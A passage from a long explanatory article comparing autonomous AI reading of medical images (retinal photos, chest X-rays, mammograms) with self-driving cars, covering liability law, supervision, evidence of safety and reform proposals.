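That promise covered very little driving. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 miles per hour, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. According to press reports in January 2026, Mercedes was leaving it out of the updated S-Class, at least for a time, because demand was weak and development was expensive. Mercedes turned to a supervised system that works on many more roads. A radiology company might likewise prefer to sell an assistant for every chest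 X-ray rather than take responsibility for the few that are most obviously normal.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the driver by law rather than by a company's promise. The government must first authorise a vehicle as self-driving, under principles that require it to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. She must also take over when the car signals her to, and loses her immunity if she doesn't in time.

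A company has to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a supervised car can drive itself, as critics said the name Autopilot could. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

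The immunity isn't available to private drivers yet. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026.

American doctors also want to be released from liability, but the AMA's policy would leave the patient to pursue the software's maker, which can be hard under American law. The British scheme releases the driver only after the government has tested the car's safety and someone else is legally required to pay. A legislature that wanted to allow AI-only reads could set the same two conditions.

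### The driver and the radiologist as supervisors

Such a law would also have to allow for several differences between a radiologist's work and a driver's. Vasquez had less than six seconds between the system's first detection of Herzberg and the crash, and McGee's car was travelling at about 28 metres per second. A radiologist seldom has to act so quickly. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists spent little time on the mammograms tagged as normal, but they could have taken longer, compared earlier images or asked a colleague. Blaming a radiologist for missing something visible is therefore fairer than blaming a driver for reacting late, unless the hospital gives her too many scans to read properly.

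A radiologist can also read a scan and form her own opinion before she sees the software's. Mock jurors in Bernstein's second experiment were much more lenient toward a radiologist who had done so. A driver can't use this defense because, although she sees the road for herself, she can't drive a stretch by hand and then compare her driving with the car's. She has to guess from the car's movements whether it has detected a hazard, and by the time she is sure it won't brake, it may be too late.

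Drivers and radiologists take different risks when they overrule the software. A driver who brakes unnecessarily usually loses a few seconds, although the car behind may hit her. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag leaves a cancer undetected, and by the detection formula a few such dismissals can outweigh all the cancers she finds that the software missed. The argument that a human supervisor makes the result worse is therefore stronger for radiology than for cars. But drivers can also do harm by overriding the car, as McGee may have done by pressing the accelerator.

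Drivers have a personal reason to pay attention because a crash could kill them. A radiologist's mistake harms someone else, usually a stranger, so her care depends on her conscience, professional standards and fear of being sued. Some drivers stop watching the road despite the danger to themselves, so the risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to keep a radiologist alert through hundreds of normal scans. System design, such as PRAIM's delayed alert, may help more.

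A crash is obvious at once, but a missed cancer may take months or years to appear, and the radiologist who missed it may never find out. A carmaker can therefore detect a bad software update within days, while a hospital could go on using a faulty program long after it began to miss tumours. The delay also makes supervision less effective, because radiologists who rarely learn which all-clears were wrong can't easily judge how far to trust the software.

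Radiology has one advantage here because hospitals keep the images, and a scan is the same whoever reads it. Researchers can run a new program on old scans from patients whose later diagnoses they know, as Kelly and colleagues did, without putting anyone at risk. A carmaker can replay recorded trips in simulation, but it has to guess how other drivers would have reacted to what the new software did.

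The legal rules for cars and radiology also differ. Some American states let driverless taxis carry passengers, and Britain has a law ready for cars that need no supervision. The FDA could authorise autonomous software for American breast screening, but federal mammography rules would still require the report to name an interpreting physician. A clinic would have to follow that rule even if the software company accepted responsibility, as Mercedes did.

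The law is less settled for other scans. Mezrich told Health Imaging that this uncertainty creates a bias towards treating AI as a tool and holding the radiologist primarily responsible. Carmakers faced similar uncertainty until legislatures dealt with it, so it need not be permanent.

### A safety record that depends on the supervisor

Lambert reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. The argument is that a machine doesn't need a human supervisor if it is safer than that person. Radiology executives make the same argument when they say software reads mammograms better than doctors do.

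A record earned under supervision can't support that conclusion. In Tesla's European dossier, cars under supervised driving had 0.20 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.39 for newer Teslas that people drove by hand on the same mix of roads. Let k be the share of the software's would-be collisions that drivers prevent by taking over. If drivers cause no collisions by taking over, the software's own rate would be

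0.20 / (1 − k)

If drivers prevent none of the software's collisions, the software alone would also have 0.20 collisions per million miles and would be about twice as safe as a human driver. If they prevent 49 per cent, the software alone would be no safer than a human. If they prevent 90 per cent, it would have 2.0 collisions per million miles, about five times the human rate. All of these are consistent with the same published record, and nobody outside Tesla knows which percentage is right. Tesla can only estimate it, because once a driver has taken over, nobody can see what the car would have done.

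This objection applies less to radiology, because the software gives its answer before the radiologist signs, and the hospital can keep that answer. PRAIM could therefore count the findings that the software missed but radiologists caught. It found few, although both may have missed others.

Even so, such a count leaves out some of what radiologists do, including providing the recall rates that exposed the badly set threshold at the London screening services. AuntMinnie's reply to Katz accepts that autonomous reading will very likely become viable, but argues that technical performance alone won't decide when.

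Waymo answered the objection for cars by removing the driver, at first in a few places, and counting the crashes. Breast screening has no comparable record, and a hospital would find it harder to collect one. Suppose software cleared 100,000 mammograms and radiologists later read a random tenth of them as a check. At the rate in PRAIM, they would find about one missed cancer. If the software began to miss twice as many, they would find two or three, and the increase could easily be chance. The hospital would have to follow all 100,000 women through cancer registries for a year or more before it could be confident the software was still working.

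## Where AI already reads images without a doctor

A few medical tools already report on images that no physician looks at. They help test explanations for why radiologists still sign off on AI reads, because anything that required a doctor for every image would have kept these tools out of use too.

### Eye photographs in American clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and the damage can be advanced before a patient notices it. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes, but many never get to an eye specialist. With LumineticsCore, made by Digital Diagnostics, the clinic that treats their diabetes can test them instead. An operator photographs each eye twice, and the software returns a diagnosis within 30 seconds, with no specialist checking it, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*.

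The software checks only for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. If it finds it, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the clinic repeats the test in a year. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the photographs must have at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. According to Mousa, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye care professional if glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the images.

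Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the pivotal trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training, and a specialist reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent. It gave a result for 96.1 per cent of patients.

Those figures would look poor in breast screening. The software missed 25 of the 198 participants who had the disease and whose results could be analysed. It cleared 581 people in all, so about one all-clear in 23 was wrong, compared with Lubarsky's figure of 3 in 10,000 for mammograms. The trial recruited extra patients at high risk, so an ordinary clinic would see fewer wrong all-clears, but still far more than 3 in 10,000. This error rate is easier to accept here because many of these patients would otherwise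 have had no examination, and the disease usually advances slowly enough for next year's test to catch it.

Digital Diagnostics also takes on some of the legal risk. Mousa reports that the company has product liability insurance and indemnifies clinics. The company reimburses damages from a wrong classification if the clinic used the device exactly as the FDA label prescribes. In a brochure, Digital Diagnostics says it is unique in assuming liability for its algorithms' performance.

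This indemnity protects the clinic more than the patient. It covers damages the clinic owes, and a clinic that used a well-tested device correctly may not owe any. When the software misses a patient's disease, it could turn out that nobody was careless and that the device performed as its maker said it would. The indemnity still matters to a family doctor, who can't read a retina well enough to check the result herself.

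Clinics bill for the test under CPT code 92229, which covers automated analysis of retinal images without a physician's interpretation. Medicare has had a national price for it since 2022. In radiology, practices can bill the professional fee only if a physician interprets the image. The AMA maintains the CPT codes, including 92229, although its delegates voted in June 2026 that AI should never decide autonomously.

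When a family clinic installs LumineticsCore, no eye specialist loses work, because the clinic never had one. Specialists may gain patients, because the software refers people with undiagnosed disease. But Katz's plan for mammograms would take reads away from radiologists who already do them.

### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, comes closer to what Katz has in mind. In 2022 it received a CE mark, the certification a device needs for sale in the European Union, to report chest X-rays on its own. It issues a final report only for X-rays it classifies as normal with very high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest.

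Hospitals are supposed to introduce Oxipit's software gradually. The company first runs it on a hospital's old X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many it could clear. The hospital then uses it under supervision before letting it report alone, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

Oxipit told The Verge that ChestLink had made no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilots, and has since claimed a sensitivity of over 99.9 per cent. An independent test found a somewhat higher error rate. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on chest films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals; 1,100 of the films were abnormal. The software would have cleared 10 of the abnormal films, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for the radiologists' own reports, as *Artificial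 intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* also notes. The radiologists did much better on critical findings than they did overall, catching 93.5 per cent. Some of the abnormalities missing from their reports were probably old or minor.

ChestLink achieved that sensitivity by clearing few films. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28 per cent, which would have spared radiologists from reading 7.8 per cent of all the films in the study. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the specificity of tools tuned this cautiously at 28 to 67 per cent.

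The saving would be larger among healthier patients. In preventive chest X-rays, between 1 and 20 per cent of films are abnormal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. At the same 28 per cent specificity, ChestLink would clear between 22 and 28 per cent of all preventive films, within the 15 to 40 per cent Oxipit advertises. But normal films are usually the quickest to read, so the share of radiologists' time saved would be smaller than the share of films cleared.

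Oxipit expected the first healthcare organisations to be using ChestLink autonomously by 2023. There appears to be no public count of the hospitals doing so in 2026, and recent business news points towards assistive uses. In March, the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose Oxipit after testing three vendors on more than 700 cases, but Oxipit (2026) says the institute will use the software to detect disease, sort the worklist and pre-fill reports, all of which leave the radiologist in place. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and may give ChestLink a stronger sales force.

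The small saving is one likely reason for the slow adoption. Another is that a patient with a normal film may still need more tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his X-ray is clear. They also point out that specialists have not agreed on what counts as normal in an elderly patient or after an operation. If software reads the easy films, radiologists are left with a more tiring list and may gradually lose their sense of what a normal chest looks like.

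Nobody has settled who is responsible for ChestLink's mistakes either. Makers of radiology tools typically state in their instructions that the professional using the tool is responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues observe that this makes little sense if no professional has seen the image.

### Britain's two rules, and tuberculosis

Britain has unusually strong reasons to use such a tool. Nash and colleagues report that the country has 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. But its medical radiation rules require a human operator to give final sign-off on the report, so they conclude that AI-only reads of X-rays are illegal. The British company behold.ai says it was cleared in 2020 to identify normal chest X-rays, but in 2022 regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every result.

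The NHS has gone further with photographs of the skin, which involve no radiation. In 2025 its advisory body NICE said that hospitals could use DERM, a program that assesses suspicious moles, while they collect more evidence about it. DERM can clear harmless-looking lesions without a dermatologist reviewing them. Assessing a mole is a much narrower task than assessing a whole chest, but the comparison suggests that the radiation rules are a real obstacle and don't just reflect what British doctors and patients want.

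Software also reads chest X-rays alone in screening for tuberculosis. The World Health Organization said in 2021 that software could replace human readers in screening people aged 15 or over. Patients with a suspicious X-ray then have their sputum tested in a laboratory, so a false alarm is usually easy to correct. National programmes and international donors pay for much of this work, often in places with few or no radiologists. As with LumineticsCore, the images would often go unread if software could not read them alone.

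### Breast screening with one reader fewer

European breast screening has plenty of radiologists by comparison, and programmes there have begun by removing the second radiologist. In 2023, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, where the ScreenTrustCAD trial took place, started using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Radiologists discuss any scan that the AI or the other radiologist flags. The programme around Copenhagen had already used AI to identify low-risk mammograms that only one radiologist needed to read. Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) found that this cut the reading workload by about a third.

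In both places, a radiologist still reads every scan and radiologists decide which women to recall. A woman whose cancer was missed can ask a named doctor about it. The public programme pays for the software and benefits from the time it saves, while in an American hospital that benefit might go to an independent radiology group. Because radiologists are still involved, the change has required little new law, but it is also weak evidence that hospitals are ready for AI-only reads.

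Germany has the largest potential market. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* reports that Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, received European certification for it as an independent second reader in October 2025. The same source puts Vara's share of German screening centres at about 40 per cent, while Vara (2026) claims more than half of the national programme and over 250,000 screenings a month. These figures count any use of Vara's software, not just its use in place of a reader. German screening rules have long required two physicians to read each mammogram, so a device certificate alone doesn't allow a clinic to drop one of them.

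In September 2026 Vara obtained certification for what it calls autonomous triage. Its software can now report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. This is close to Katz's plan. Vara says no other breast AI has such a certificate. The certificate applies only to organised screening, not to women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

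Vara's best-known evidence is still PRAIM, which the company funded, according to MedTech Dive, and in which radiologists read the normal-tagged scans too.

The company largely credits its certificate to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's threshold, tracks changes in scanners and in the software's daily results, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. A system like this would probably have caught the badly set threshold at the London screening services. It would be less likely to catch a fault that made the software miss more cancers while flagging the usual number of women.

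The certificate lets Vara offer autonomous triage across Europe, but national guidelines decide whether a screening programme may use it. In a post about the certification, Vara says programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow". The company hopes guideline writers will now consider it and researchers will study it in practice.

### Four conditions, and a tool that met them all

The tools differ most in who answers for a mistake.

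| Tool | What it decides | When it can't clear the patient | Who answers for a miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether an adult with diabetes has one eye disease | Eye specialist | Maker, if the clinic followed the label | Insurers, per test |
| AI as one of two readers | Whether a mammogram looks suspicious | Radiologists confer | Radiologist and programme | Screening programme |
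| ChestLink | Whether a chest X-ray is free of abnormalities | Radiologist reads the film | Unsettled | Hospital |
| Vara's autonomous triage | Whether a screening mammogram is clearly normal | At least one radiologist reads it | Unsettled | Screening programme, if guidelines allow |

Judging by these cases, an AI-only read seems to need a narrow task, a safe referral when the software's confidence is low, somebody who accepts liability, and a way to be paid. ChestLink's task is less narrow than it seems, because calling a chest X-ray normal means ruling out every abnormality it could show. This may be why the software can safely clear so few films.

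The two tools for which liability is unsettled are also the two with little visible use. Liability may be holding back AI-only reads, but Vara's certificate is only a few months old and ChestLink's savings are small, which could also explain the pattern. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

LumineticsCore meets all four conditions, but it spread slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims under its billing code up to June 2023, a count that includes rival products. Even if the study's data missed nine claims in ten, the tests would have reached well under 1 per cent of the about 38 million Americans with diabetes.

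Its use has probably grown since then. Nine of Labcorp's testing centres in Alabama have installed it, according to Medical Device Network. In January 2026, Digital Diagnostics summarised a webinar it had held on how the hospital chains HCA and SSM use autonomous AI in primary care. But these individual customers don't show that the test has become routine.

The slow start may be because small clinics have little to gain financially. Suppose a practice has 300 patients with diabetes, tests half of them each year, and receives $45 a test. It takes in $6,750 a year, which has to cover a special camera, the software and staff time. Referring all 300 to an eye specialist instead would cost the practice almost nothing, even if many of them never go. Meeting the four conditions makes an AI-only read possible, but somebody also has to gain enough from it to change how they work. This obstacle should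 be smaller in radiology, because a large hospital can spread its costs over far more scans.

### Proposals to extend the list

Some reformers, including the AMA, want to make developers liable for defective products. A legislature could go further and require every maker of autonomous software to offer an indemnity like the one Digital Diagnostics offers. The main objection is that one defect can harm people at many hospitals at once, and a young company could go bankrupt before it had paid them all. Makers would also have a reason to write narrow labels, since a clinic that uses the software outside its label loses the indemnity.

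A no-fault scheme would pay patients for missed findings without asking who was careless. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries this way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose, and it could put a similar charge on each AI-only read. But this could cost more than a radiologist. Software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent would miss 60 of the 600 cancers in the earlier example of 100,000 mammograms. Paying $100,000 for each missed cancer would require a charge of $60 a scan, compared with the earlier estimate of $35 for a radiologist.

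The scheme would be much cheaper if it paid only for cancers that a human reader would have caught. If a human reader would have caught 8 per cent of the misses, as in the British data from Kelly and colleagues, the scheme would compensate about five women, at $5 a scan. Sweden and Denmark already use such a test for medical injuries in general, asking broadly whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the harm. But experts would have to look back at each scan and judge whether the tumour was visible, and hindsight would bias them as it does in a malpractice trial.

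Under a legal safe harbour, a hospital could not be sued for negligence over an AI-only read if it had met certain conditions, such as using authorised software and monitoring its results. This would give hospital lawyers the settled rule they lack. But patients would lose a claim and get nothing in return unless the law made someone else pay, as Britain did when it released users of self-driving cars from liability. The conditions can also go out of date, and a hospital might meet all of them while its software failed in a way legislators had not foreseen.

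The AMA's October 2026 framework, which is not binding, would instead give AI more authority as evidence builds up. As Kallur summarises it, a provider should ask four sets of questions: what clinical function the AI performs; what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is accountable. The provider should keep revisiting the questions about evidence and oversight, so the AI could lose authority as well as gain it.

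A breast screening programme could first run software alongside its radiologists without acting on its results, then let it replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. If the results held up, the software could clear the least suspicious tenth of mammograms alone, while the programme followed those women through cancer registries. The programme would let it clear more only after counting the cancers it had missed.

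The AMA's own policies may not allow the last of those steps. The policy its delegates adopted in 2026 requires AI used for diagnosis to be part of a physician-led team, according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March also sought model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". If a physician must direct the software however well it performs, no evidence could qualify it to read images alone.

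A more basic objection to giving AI authority in steps is that some of the evidence for each step can come only from taking it. Tests on stored images can provide some evidence beforehand, but they can't show whether women will keep coming to a screening programme where AI alone reads their mammograms, or how a jury will treat a hospital that uses AI this way.

It may also be hard to take authority back from the AI. ATMON can return a site to full reading at once, but only if radiologists are available. A hospital that wants this protection has to keep some of the radiologists it had hoped to do without, or contract with others who can step in at short notice.
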